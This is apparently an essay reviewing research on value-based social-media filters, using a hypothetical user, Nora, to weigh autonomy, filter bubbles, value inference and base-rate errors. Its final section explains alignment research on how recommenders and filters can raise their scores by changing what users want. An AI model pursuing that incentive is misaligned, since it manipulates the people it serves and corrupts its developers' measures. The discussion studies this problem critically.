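Nys and Engelen object to this type of argument. They say that accidents of circumstance make people's decisions less than rational all the time, so critics can't assume that users would have been autonomous without the influence. Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees, and that algorithms target individual weaknesses in a way that everyday life doesn't. This answer works well for Nora, who might have missed some of the stories in a newspaper, but not because they covered the subject that troubled her most.

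Graff's account still needs evidence that the risk is real, and Graff leaves a fuller review of that evidence to later work. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, also insist on testing, because they think a person can be both manipulated and autonomous. They imagine an app called Breakthrough, which reminds people of their goals and prompts them to question social expectations. A user named Cordula reflects carefully, drops several old friends and trains for a triathlon. She endorses these changes and can explain why, yet the app seems to have too much power over her life. If they are right, showing that a filter manipulates people doesn't establish that it makes them less autonomous. The example also suggests that a user's sincere approval of a filter doesn't settle whether its influence was legitimate.

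### Authenticity and sorting by resemblance

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, asks how algorithms affect a person's ability to be authentic. One part of authenticity, in Brown's account, is acting on desires one endorses. Brown follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in distinguishing first-order desires, which are spontaneous wants, from second-order desires, which are wants about those wants. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of that craving. The other part of authenticity is self-understanding, since people can't live by their deeper desires without knowing what they are.

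Nora's first-order desire is to avoid the stories, but we can't infer her second-order desire from that. If she is ashamed of looking away and wishes she could face them, the filter makes it easier for her to be someone she doesn't want to be. But if she has decided, after too many bad nights, that reading about neglect does her mother no good, the filter helps her.

Brown is more hopeful than most critics that algorithms can help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". Such recommendations predict one person's behaviour from that of similar people, which is the actuarial reasoning insurers use.

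Casey Doyle, another philosopher, objects to actuarial reasoning about a person's mind. He argues that what a person believes and wants is up to her, and that she can expect others to treat her as an exception to generalisations about her group. Brown replies that House didn't simply accept an algorithm's conclusion. She used the recommendations to raise a question that only she could answer. It also seems reasonable to learn from people like oneself. Someone deciding whether to have a child, for instance, might ask how similar people have found parenthood.

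Brown's defence is much weaker when a filter hides content. House saw what the algorithms recommended, so she could think about what they had apparently inferred. Nora doesn't notice anything unusual, so she has no prompt to ask why she avoids the subject. If the filter hides the stories because other women of her age tend to skip them, it treats her as a typical member of a group without giving her a chance to disagree.

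Even visible recommendations can mislead people about themselves if they are unexplained. In another of Brown's examples, Farah, a progressive Muslim, keeps seeing content aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like one and limits contact with her conservative relatives. But she may be seeing this content only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population.

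### What the user never learns

People can contest a decision only if they know about it. Susser and his co-authors note that people stop noticing technology once they are used to it and attend only to what it shows them. Suppression is even harder to notice, because another post takes the hidden story's place in the feed. After a few months without stories about neglect, Nora may conclude that nursing homes have improved, although she has read nothing that says so. This is a realistic worry, since Bonicalzi and colleagues cite research in which people trusted algorithmically recommended news to portray the world accurately.

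This argument applies even if the filter has identified Nora's values perfectly, because she still can't check its conclusions, challenge them, or decide that she would rather use something else.

The obvious remedy is to tell her that the filter is hiding stories, but the notice is hard to word. Saying that it has hidden 14 stories about neglect in nursing homes could upset her nearly as much as the headlines would, and saying only that it has hidden "some content" gives her nothing specific to contest. The best compromise is probably a count with a list she can open when she feels ready. She would also need to know why the filter hid each story, but Bonicalzi and her co-authors warn that user-friendly explanations can sound plausible and still misdescribe what the software did.

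Much of the objection disappears if Nora asked for the filter. People seem to want tools that limit their later choices. Brown describes an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which participants could set screen time limits that they couldn't easily override. Without any incentive, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. The experiment reduced screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. If someone can reasonably commit in January to using her phone less in March, she can presumably also commit to reading less about neglect.

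But people notice a screen-time limit whenever it stops them, and it applies regardless of what they were about to read. A request to hide stories about neglect covers stories that Nora can't foresee, including one that names her mother's nursing home. Graff says that an autonomous person who has made a decision either follows it or knowingly revokes it, and a silent filter gives Nora little occasion to revoke hers. Requests could expire instead, as they do after three days on Threads. Nora might prefer three months, with an exception for her mother's home. The charge of hidden influence would then have little force.

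### Values that grow from unwanted encounters

Nora's advance consent reflects what she values now, but she may come to care about other things. People often acquire values through experiences they wouldn't have chosen. Brown doubts that Ellie House would have asked for sapphic music if Spotify had played only what she requested. Brown also cites research suggesting that people construct certain preferences only when someone asks about them.

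A value-based filter can hide content that might have changed a user's values. In the scheme that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested, someone who gives tradition a weight of −1 will see few posts that express it, however persuasive they are. The scoring formula has no term for values the user might come to hold. Over time, a filter's estimate of a user's values may also become more accurate simply because the user has had less chance to change. Bonicalzi and her co-authors worry that people who rarely meet challenging views may start to avoid them elsewhere, and that repeated recommendations can make a category central to someone's identity when it wasn't before. All this could happen even if the operator gained nothing from it.

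Defenders can reply that people have always chosen their newspapers and friends. A lifelong reader of a left-wing paper also misses many of the best arguments for tradition, but few people would say she has lost her autonomy. Bonicalzi and her co-authors agree that autonomy can't mean freedom from every outside influence, because psychologists have found that circumstances and other people shape even the traits we consider most our own. They add that a filter can support autonomy by removing unreliable sources for readers with little time.

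This reply defeats any argument that treats selection by others as harmful in itself. But a personalised filter can remove, all at once, several safeguards that newspaper readers had. They knew their paper's politics and could see its rivals' front pages at the newsstand. They read the same edition as everyone else, so a friend could tell them what it had left out. And the editor did not know which stories any particular reader found hardest to read.

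The growth argument also has problems. House's discovery came from commercial recommenders, so algorithmic selection can broaden people as well as confine them. Unwanted encounters can also make people worse, for example by drawing them into a conspiracy theory. Somebody has to decide which changes count as growth, and critics who would decide for the user are claiming the same kind of authority they don't want filters to have.

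Letting users decide how far they want to be challenged is more consistent. Their choice would be a meta-preference, a preference about their own preferences, including which changes to them they would accept. A recovering alcoholic might welcome challenges to his politics but not to his sobriety. Brown suggests that a recommender could show users how it has categorised them and ask whether they want more of that kind of content. A filter could do the same for what it hides, although people can't describe in advance every encounter that would matter to them.

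### The filter bubble

Worries about personalised news predate these filters. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned against Negroponte's idea of the Daily Me in *Republic.com* (2001), arguing that citizens of a democracy need to come across material they didn't choose and to share some experiences with one another. In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser gave the problem its lasting name, the filter bubble, in a book that warned of what people lose when everyone sees a different selection.

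Researchers have not settled how common filter bubbles are. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey, cites one review with "Fact or fallacy" in its title and another called "Echo chamber? what echo chamber?" *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) calls the evidence mixed. It cites a 2015 Facebook study in which Bakshy, Messing and Adamic found that the ranking algorithm reduced people's exposure to opposing political content by 5–8%, and that users' own choices reduced it more. It also cites research by Flaxman, Goel and Rao, who found that reaching news through search engines and social media increased ideological segregation but exposed some people to more opposing views. It is hard in studies like these to separate the software's effects from what users would have done anyway.

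The results also depend on what researchers measure. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025) reports stronger bubbles when content is sorted into finer categories. This matters for value-based filters, because a study that counted only topics would miss a feed in which every post on a topic expressed the same values.

So the evidence doesn't support the strong claim that algorithms have cut most people off from opposing views. But it is only limited reassurance about value-based filters, since it comes from feeds that weren't designed to filter by values. The Facebook result may even be a reason for concern, because if people's own choices narrow their news more than ranking does, software that makes those choices for them, thoroughly and in advance, could narrow it further.

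Some people want a filter bubble for good reason. *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025) discusses "protective filter bubbles", which shield people from hate speech, political persecution or distressing media. It concludes that bubbles aren't bad in themselves, but that they can leave people without enough common ground to talk to others. Nora's filter is arguably a protective bubble, and by sparing her the stories, it would leave her poorly prepared to talk with another resident's daughter who has read them.

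Bergstrom and West, in *Your Own Private Truman Show*, expect the loss of common ground to get worse. They describe personal AI models that would find information and rewrite it to suit each user's beliefs and values, leaving each person in a separate bubble. They argue that such a society couldn't make good collective decisions because it would have no shared understanding of the world. They concede that people may prefer authentic human work and that such models may never become popular. Their prediction is also about software that writes content, which goes well beyond hiding it.

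### Whose values should a feed serve?

*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) makes the broader objection that the values built into today's feeds mostly concern the individual user's experience, with much less weight given to goods that people can only have together, such as a working democracy.

Filters could reduce the pressure to fix problems even if they were perfectly loyal and every user had agreed to them. For example, the people most distressed by stories about neglect in nursing homes are likely to be the residents' relatives, who are also the most likely to complain to an inspector. If filters hide the stories from all of them, each may feel better while the homes come under less pressure to improve, which a survey of user satisfaction wouldn't detect.

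Bernstein and his co-authors propose building societal values into ranking. Engineers would have a language model rate posts on a measure that social scientists have already tested, much as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues later did with the Schwartz values. Their main example is an eight-part scale of antidemocratic attitudes that includes support for partisan violence. In online experiments with American partisans, feeds that took these ratings into account reduced animosity towards the other party. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that users were just as engaged with these feeds as with an engagement-based one.

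It is hard to turn a value into a rating. Under the published instructions for partisan violence, the model gives a post 3 if it supports violence, calls the other side names and also uses emotion or exaggeration. A post gets 2 if it doesn't support violence but does one of the other two things, and 1 if it does none of them. A calmly worded post in favour of violence fits none of the three ratings, although it may be the most dangerous kind. Bernstein and his co-authors acknowledge that a measure never fully captures the value it stands for.

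Defenders of personal filters can answer that personal values needn't be selfish. The 19 Schwartz values include caring, universal concern and societal security, and users can give these as much weight as they like. This is a good reply to the claim that personal filters only serve private enjoyment, but it doesn't fully answer the point about democratic debate. If Nora gives caring a high weight, she sees more posts that express caring, which doesn't expose her to the views of people who rank their values differently.

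If a feed is to serve society as well as its user, someone must decide what society values. Bernstein and his co-authors ask whether a single chief executive should have that power. Facebook's record isn't encouraging. When it tried to promote meaningful interactions between friends, it ended up spreading more misinformation. It also tried demoting posts that users considered "bad for the world", then cancelled the change because people used Facebook less.

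Governments are hardly a safer choice. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a shorter version of the same researchers' argument, asks whether the First Amendment would let the American government have any say, and what would happen if an autocratic state imposed its values.

People who want to protect democracy disagree about what that requires. Demoting likely misinformation might help public debate, but it would also demote sources that part of the public trusts. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought democracy depends on public spaces for debate. Nancy Fraser replied that marginalised groups don't have equal access to those spaces and need to form their own, which she called counterpublics. Bernstein and colleagues note that engagement ranking can help such groups form by connecting like-minded people, but can also help their harassers find an audience. A feed designed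 to give everyone the same public debate might therefore weaken groups that need some distance from it.

They recommend stating the competing values openly and measuring what happens when a feed favours one over another. In the shorter version, they suggest settling conflicts through some combination of democratic participation and a bill of rights. This would at least make the choices visible, unlike Nora's filter, but a majority could still outvote her on what she sees. Letting each person pick a filter from an outside provider would avoid much of the problem but, as the researchers point out, very few people change a default, so whoever sets it will be choosing for almost everyone.

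## Whether values can be inferred from behaviour

Both sides have assumed that the software can find out what a person values. If it can't, Nora's filter may be hiding the nursing-home stories because it is wrong about what she values. Developers would like to infer values from behaviour because that takes no effort from the user. But theorists have found obstacles that more behavioural data won't remove, and experiments suggest that asking people about their values also has problems.

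### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. A platform can make the same mistake by serving more of whatever people consume. The researchers assume that the platform only wants its users to be happy, so their result doesn't depend on the platform putting profit ahead of users.

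In their model, the user has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. While it is interested, it gets an average benefit *v* from each post. Every post also takes time the user could have spent on something else, and *W* is the value of that alternative. After each post, there is a probability *q* that the reflective self wants another. The impulsive self reacts only to the post on the screen. With probability *p*, a post appeals to it, and the user then moves on to the next post even if the reflective self has had enough. Kleinberg and his co-authors call *p* the "moreishness" of the content.

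On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) posts. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user scrolling for another *p*/(1 − *p*) posts, which bring no benefit but still cost *W* each. So, on average:

posts viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The platform can observe how many posts the user views, but not the benefit. The table applies the formulas to an invented case in which *v* is 3 and *W* is 1.

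| Feed | *q* | *p* | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| More moreish | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Much more moreish | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 1/2 | 4/5 | 6 | 0 |

The average session grows from two posts to three whether the platform makes the original feed interesting for longer or makes it more moreish. The first change raises the user's benefit by half and the second cuts it by a quarter, but the platform sees the same increase in engagement. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions keep getting longer until the user gets no net benefit. Beyond that point, the user's reflective self stops opening the app. This would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

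An independent filter has the same problem. Kleinberg and his co-authors point out that a browser plug-in that re-ranks posts based on the user's activity would also have to favour whatever the user engages with, unless it had other information.

Engagement is sometimes a good guide to what a user values. The researchers prove that maximising engagement nearly maximises the user's benefit if none of the content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value to the user. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling. But a value-based filter can't rely on this result, because it is of little use unless posts differ a lot in their value to the user.

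Other information can help separate the two selves. The platform could survey users after a session, or ask how long they had meant to stay and compare that with how long they did. It could check whether people who have longer sessions also come back less often, which would suggest moreish content. It could also suggest a break. If many users leave as soon as the suggestion appears, the reflective self had probably already finished. Each method relies on an assumption about people, such as that a break gives the reflective self a chance to decide. Kleinberg and his co-authors acknowledge that such assumptions can't come from the data alone.

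The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that the user's preferences are fixed and that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. The second assumption matters in practice. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually want with those based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. So a filter built by asking users whether they enjoyed the content may differ from one built by asking whether it was a good use of their time.

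### Telling wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general limit. They study software that infers what a person wants from what that person does. To do this, the software also needs an account of how the person gets from wants to actions, including every bias and mistake. They call this account the planner.

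Nora's scrolling shows why it is difficult to infer values from behaviour, since at least four accounts of what she wants predict the same scrolling. She may not want stories about neglect and be good at avoiding them, or she may want them but flinch at the headlines. She might want nothing in particular and scroll out of habit. In principle, she could even want the opposite of everything she chooses and get it wrong every time.

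Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any set of wants is compatible with any pattern of behaviour, given a suitable planner, meaning a rule that turns wants into behaviour. The planner can be one that produces the same behaviour whatever the person wants. More data doesn't help, because the result holds even when the person's behaviour in every situation is known.

The paper's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this kind of ambiguity, doesn't work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the wants and the planner together, and some of the shortest programs describe implausible people. A programmer can describe a Nora who wants nothing by writing down her behaviour and adding a zero for her wants. Describing a perfectly rational Nora takes one more rule, that she wants to do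 exactly what she does. A believable account is probably longer, because it has to record how strongly she flinches and at which headlines.

Simplicity isn't even enough to tell a believable account from its reverse. If the programmer puts a minus sign in front of both Nora's wants and her planner, the new program predicts the same behaviour and is barely longer than the old one.

These results depend on using a programming language in which such changes are short to write. The claim that believable accounts are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. One is that people disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, so a believable account has to include many judgments that the behaviour doesn't settle.

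The way round the problem is to add what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A common one is that people usually choose what they want and otherwise make random errors. But many errors aren't random. If Nora flinches every time, software built on this assumption will infer that she doesn't want the stories. Developers can also assume that people have a particular bias, such as impatience. Kleinberg and his co-authors do something similar when they side with the reflective self.

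Another option is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but her opponent Bob is betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confidence that he has the better cards. These opposite motives lead to the same call. Someone who could see whether Alice was calculating odds or reading Bob's face could tell which motive she had. A filter can't observe Nora's reasoning, so the closest it can get is to ask her and assume that she knows the answer and will give it honestly.

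People infer values from behaviour all the time and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that people share normative assumptions. So the theorem doesn't show that inferring values is hopeless, but it does mean that predicting a user's behaviour correctly isn't enough to confirm that a filter has found their values. Software that predicted every post Nora would skip could still be completely wrong about what she wants to know. To check whether the software is right about her values, researchers need other evidence, such as a questionnaire.

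### What X promoted and what its users valued

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues made this kind of comparison for an engagement ranker in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). They recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their own values and installed a browser extension that collected their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their For You feed, which is X's personalised selection. A language model rated the posts for the 19 Schwartz values, and the researchers worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed.

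The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with the values expressed in their feed, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties. Among those posts, the values X promoted had a correlation of −0.150 with the users' own, so X tended to promote the posts that matched users' values less well.

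The misalignment was greater for Democrats. X was more likely to promote posts expressing conservation values, such as rule conformity and tradition, and less likely to promote posts expressing self-transcendence values, such as caring. The table gives the average correlation with users' own values for each party.

| Values in… | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts X promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
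| Posts users believed X promoted | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts users liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Members of both parties overestimated how well the algorithm suited them. This is another reason to be careful with surveys in which users say a filter represents them well.

The engagement figures suggest an explanation. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, probably because people often reply to argue. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranker could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats argue with posts they dislike, the ranker may show them more such posts to argue with.

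This explanation is plausible but unproven. The engagement data covered 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people over 24 hours, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues say researchers still need to test the mechanism with a causal experiment. Their replication found the same gap between the parties, but a slightly positive correlation for Republicans (0.037), so the evidence of misalignment is much firmer for Democrats. The data are also two years old, and the ranking code X published in January 2026 centres on a newer model.

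Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says the study found that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That claim goes beyond the paper's figures, in which most likes and reposts went to posts that fitted users' values.

An earlier study of Twitter supports a similar conclusion to Epstein's. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that users only slightly preferred the tweets in their engagement-ranked timeline to those in a chronological one, and were less likely to prefer the political tweets that the ranker chose. In Twitter's internal tests, however, the ranker had increased the time people spent on the platform.

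A value-based filter that treats every reaction as approval will get some people's values backwards. But some kinds of behaviour are much better evidence than others, so a developer could have the filter learn from follows and reposts and largely ignore replies. This would be a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but one supported by survey evidence. The filter's inferences would still contain a lot of error, since the highest correlation in the table is only 0.408. Deliberate signals are also scarce. Epstein's team recorded 31,536 post views in the same 24 hours, over thirty for every reaction they could analyse. People like Nora, who mostly scroll, give a filter little evidence except their scrolling, which is the hardest kind of behaviour to interpret.

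### Whether people recognise their values in a feed

If behaviour is poor evidence, a filter can ask people about their values directly. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise feeds built from their answers. In the first experiment, 141 people completed a values questionnaire. The researchers then ranked posts from each person's X feed by one of that person's top values and showed the result beside X's ranking, without labels. Participants had to say which feed had more content reflecting that value.

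Participants were right in 76.1% of 564 trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About 37% of them were right in all four of their trials, which someone guessing would manage about 6% of the time. Some values were much easier to recognise than others, as this selection shows.

| Value used for ranking | Trials | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rule conformity | 16 | 93.8% |
| Preservation of nature | 10 | 90.0% |
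| Caring | 39 | 89.7% |
| Universal concern | 55 | 89.1% |
| Self-directed thoughts | 84 | 72.6% |
| Self-directed actions | 71 | 62.0% |
| Interpersonal conformity | 17 | 47.1% |

Most of these samples are small, so the exact order means little. Dominance, for example, scored 100%, but in only four trials. The researchers suggest that people may find a value such as caring easier to understand than self-directed actions. X's feed may also already contain many posts that express openness to change, in which case ranking by those values would make less difference.

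In the second experiment, 250 people set sliders themselves. Depending on their group, they could move one to five sliders, or all 19. They identified their own feed 63.4% of the time. Those who changed a single slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more. The researchers got similar results when they replaced X's ranking with a random order, so participants weren't simply recognising X's usual feed.

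These experiments show that people can see the scoring method's effect on a feed. Participants in the main task only had to tell the feeds apart, so the results don't show whether people liked the feeds, were better off with them, or would have kept using them. A feed that took a value to extremes might be easier to recognise but worse to read. Participants also saw only the top 20 posts, so they couldn't judge whether the ranking had left out something they would have wanted. The experiments didn't test whether software can infer values from behaviour, since the weights came from a questionnaire or from the participants themselves.

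The sliders also provide a test of the questionnaire. Among the 47 people who could move all 19, the average correlation between their measured values and the weights they chose was 0.39. The correlation was positive for 93.6% of them, so people seem to want feeds that broadly reflect their values. But a correlation of 0.39 means that a person's values account for only about 15% of the variation in the weights. Some of the rest may be noise, since participants used an unfamiliar tool for a few minutes. Some is probably a real difference between what people care about and what they want to read, as with the participant who valued nature but turned that slider down.

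### Better ways of asking

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) examined why people read things they don't endorse. They surveyed and interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Participants mostly blamed the algorithm, which they said prioritised engagement over the quality they wanted. The researchers had excluded four people who showed no gap, so the study can't be used to estimate how common the gap is.

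The participants then designed a news feed for a fictional person. They prioritised accuracy and diversity but left room for posts the person would find entertaining or personally relevant. The resulting feeds had more reliable sources than one built to maximise engagement, and participants found them more satisfying. The feeds also reflected the fictional person's social relationships, which a fixed list of weights would miss.

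Kim and colleagues used a fictional reader so that participants would be less tempted to give answers that sound good. But this also removes most of the conflict between the two selves, because choosing serious news for somebody else takes no self-control. The study is better evidence of what young people consider a good feed than of what they would want when they are tired.

Another difficulty is that people leave things out when they describe what they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* calls this the articulation gap. Someone who asks for light-hearted humour may not have thought about how much sarcasm they can stand until they see a sarcastic post. Psychologists have similarly found that people tend to believe they understand something well until they have to explain it step by step, and that they plan for things to go smoothly.

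The paper's proposed remedy is an interview with a language model. The model asks what the feed is for, which topics belong in it, and what makes a post useful or unwelcome, giving examples of cases the user may have overlooked. The researchers tested this on 400 people, who each began by writing a description of a feed. In half of the experiment's conditions, people then had the interview. In the other half, they received similar written instructions and could revise their description alone. The software used each description to filter and rank real posts from Bluesky.

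Of the people who had the interview, 48% preferred the new feed to the one from their original description, 29% preferred the original and 23% had no preference. Those who revised alone were split almost evenly. The interview helped most when the original description had left out a person's more specific preferences, and people didn't find it significantly more tiring or frustrating. This is good evidence that questions from a language model can improve a request, although just over half of those interviewed didn't prefer the result. The interview also covers what people want from a particular feed, which may have little to do with their lasting values.

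Much of this evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Michael Bernstein of Stanford and Tiziano Piccardi of Johns Hopkins, for instance, worked on the X study, the slider experiments and the interviews. Other groups still need to repeat the main results.

### Why an accurate filter can hide so much

Even a filter with a good estimate of its user's values will make mistakes, and their effect depends on how common unwanted posts are. Suppose that Nora wouldn't want 50 of the next 1,000 posts in her feed, and that her filter correctly classifies 95% of the wanted posts and 95% of the unwanted ones. These numbers are invented, and 95% is generous for a judgment about values. On average, the results would be as follows.

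| | Filter hides | Filter shows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unwanted posts | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| 950 wanted posts | 47.5 | 902.5 |

Half of the posts the filter hides are ones Nora wanted to see, because wanted posts far outnumber unwanted ones. The filter wrongly hides 5% of the 950 wanted posts and correctly hides 95% of the 50 unwanted ones, which is about 48 posts in each case. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it also explains why many positive results in screening for a rare disease are false alarms.

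The proportion of hidden posts that are mistakes falls quickly as the share of unwanted posts rises. If half of the 1,000 posts were unwanted, only 5% of the hidden ones would be mistakes. This helps email filters, because junk makes up a large share of email. Filtering a feed of posts from accounts the user chose to follow is much harder. If only 10 of the 1,000 posts were unwanted, about five in every six hidden posts would be mistakes.

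Supporters can reply that Nora still sees 95% of what she wanted, and that she could never have read everything. This is fair if the mistakes are random, since losing one holiday photograph in twenty does no harm. But a filter that infers a user's values wrongly will repeat the same kind of mistake. If Nora's filter treats her distress as indifference, a large share of the 47.5 wanted posts it hides could be about the care of elderly people, and she might lose nearly everything on that subject.

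### Mistakes that nobody can report

The filter looks excellent to Nora, because only 2.5 of the 905 posts she sees are unwanted, or about one in 360. If a researcher asked her to rate those posts, the filter would get almost full marks, but her ratings would not cover the posts it hid. The El Malki team's check of Bonsai had the same limitation.

Nora can complain about the 2.5 unwanted posts but not about the 47.5 wanted ones she never saw, so her corrections all push the filter towards hiding more. Suppose her complaints make the filter stricter, so that it catches 99% of unwanted posts but also hides 10% of wanted ones. On average, it then hides 49.5 posts she didn't want and 95 that she did, so about two-thirds of what it hides is a mistake. Yet only about one in 1,700 of the posts she sees is now unwanted, so any measure based on visible posts would show an improvement.

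The gap in the data can also make a wrong estimate look right. After a few months, Nora's history contains no stories about neglect, because the filter never showed her any. If the software infers what she cares about by counting what she reads, it will find no sign of interest in the subject and become more confident in its original guess. This can happen even if Nora's values haven't changed, and the problem is harder if they have changed in response to the filter.

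The filter could partly remedy this by showing a few hidden posts at random, which would inconvenience Nora only slightly. In the original example, a random sample of ten hidden posts would almost certainly include at least one that she wanted, which would show the developers that the filter was too strict. But a small sample could easily miss a rare and important post, such as a report that names her mother's nursing home.

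The developers would also have to interpret her reaction to the sample. If a story about neglect reappears in her feed and she scrolls past it, they have only the same kind of behaviour that caused the filter's original error. They would do better to ask her whether she is glad to have seen the story.

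## Whether a filter gains by changing what its user wants

A filter can misread Nora's values, and what it shows her may also change them. If it does, and developers judge the filter by how satisfied she is later, it can score higher by making her easier to satisfy. This can happen without anyone intending it, because software that adjusts itself to raise a score will keep whatever raised it, whether that improved the choice of posts or made the user less demanding.

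Nearly all the research on this problem uses simulated people, and most of it concerns recommenders and chatbots. The effect sizes don't apply to filters, but the reasoning does, because hiding posts also determines what a user sees.

### A model in which preferences can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. They start from the standard model of a system that makes a series of choices, and let the user's preferences change along the way. Simplified for a filter, the model has five parts:

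- The preference state, θₜ, is whatever affects the user's judgment of a feed on day *t*, including tastes, beliefs and moods.
- The action, aₜ, is the feed that remains that day after the filter has hidden the rest.
- The transition, T(θₜ₊₁ | θₜ, aₜ), gives the probability of each preference state tomorrow, given today's state and today's feed.
- The reward, R(θₜ, aₜ), is how well that feed satisfies someone in that state.
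- The horizon, *h*, is the number of days over which the developers add up the reward.

total score = R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + … + R(θₕ, aₕ)

If today's feed affects tomorrow's preferences, a filter rewarded for satisfying its user each day can also raise its total reward by making her easier to satisfy. Without that effect, the best filter would pick the most satisfying feed each day. Each day's reward depends on that day's preferences, so a gain in satisfaction counts the same whether the filter came to understand the user better or changed what she wants.

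Suppose a varied feed satisfies a user 60% of the time and doesn't change her preferences. A narrow feed, which hides all but a few kinds of post, satisfies her only 50% of the time for the first ten days. By then she has lost interest in the hidden kinds, and the narrow feed satisfies her 80% of the time.

| Horizon | Varied feed | Narrowing feed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 6 | 5 |
| 15 days | 9 | 9 |
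| 30 days | 18 | 21 |
| 100 days | 60 | 77 |

The varied feed satisfies users more over ten days, the two feeds are level after 15, and the narrowing feed is well ahead after 100. Developers who sincerely wanted satisfied users, and who measured satisfaction for 100 days, would choose the narrowing feed.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version. They consider a user with two possible preference states who can't return from the second to the first. If the system's long-run average reward is higher after the change than any it could achieve without it, a system with a long enough horizon always does better by making the change. The example meets this condition because 0.8 is more than 0.6.

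### A filter judged by complaints

The same thing can happen if developers judge a filter by how rarely people complain. If a satisfactory day is one without a complaint, the varied feed draws complaints on 40 of 100 days and the narrowing feed on 23 (5 of the first 10 days and 18 of the other 90).

A filter that hides posts may avoid the ten bad days altogether, because Nora can't complain about posts she never saw. If the narrow feed also satisfied her 0.6 of the time during those ten days, it would be ahead from day 11. A short horizon therefore gives less protection when a filter hides posts and its developers count complaints.

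Complaints can also fall because the users who complain most have left. Suppose that 900 of a filter's 1,000 users complain once a month and the other 100 complain ten times, an average of 1.9 complaints each. If the 100 stop using the filter, the average drops to 1, although the filter works no better for anyone. The filter hasn't changed anyone's values, but its developers would see complaints fall just as they would if it had.

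### Incentives that software may or may not act on

Real software may not follow an incentive that exists in a model. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), an early paper on the problem, separates three conditions. An incentive is present if changing users would improve the software's score, revealed if the learning method would pick this up given enough training and capacity, and pursued only if the software acts on it.

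To test which methods reveal such incentives, the researchers built a small game in which cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. They set the software to maximise only the current round's points, so it should never cooperate. With ordinary learning methods, it almost never did. But it often cooperated when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Copies that happened to cooperate had earned more points by the time they were compared, so the training kept them.

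The researchers then simulated a news recommender. They assumed that seeing an article increases a reader's interest in similar ones, and that readers who dislike the top article use the service less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers drift further. The training increased drift only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and reduced it in less accurate ones.

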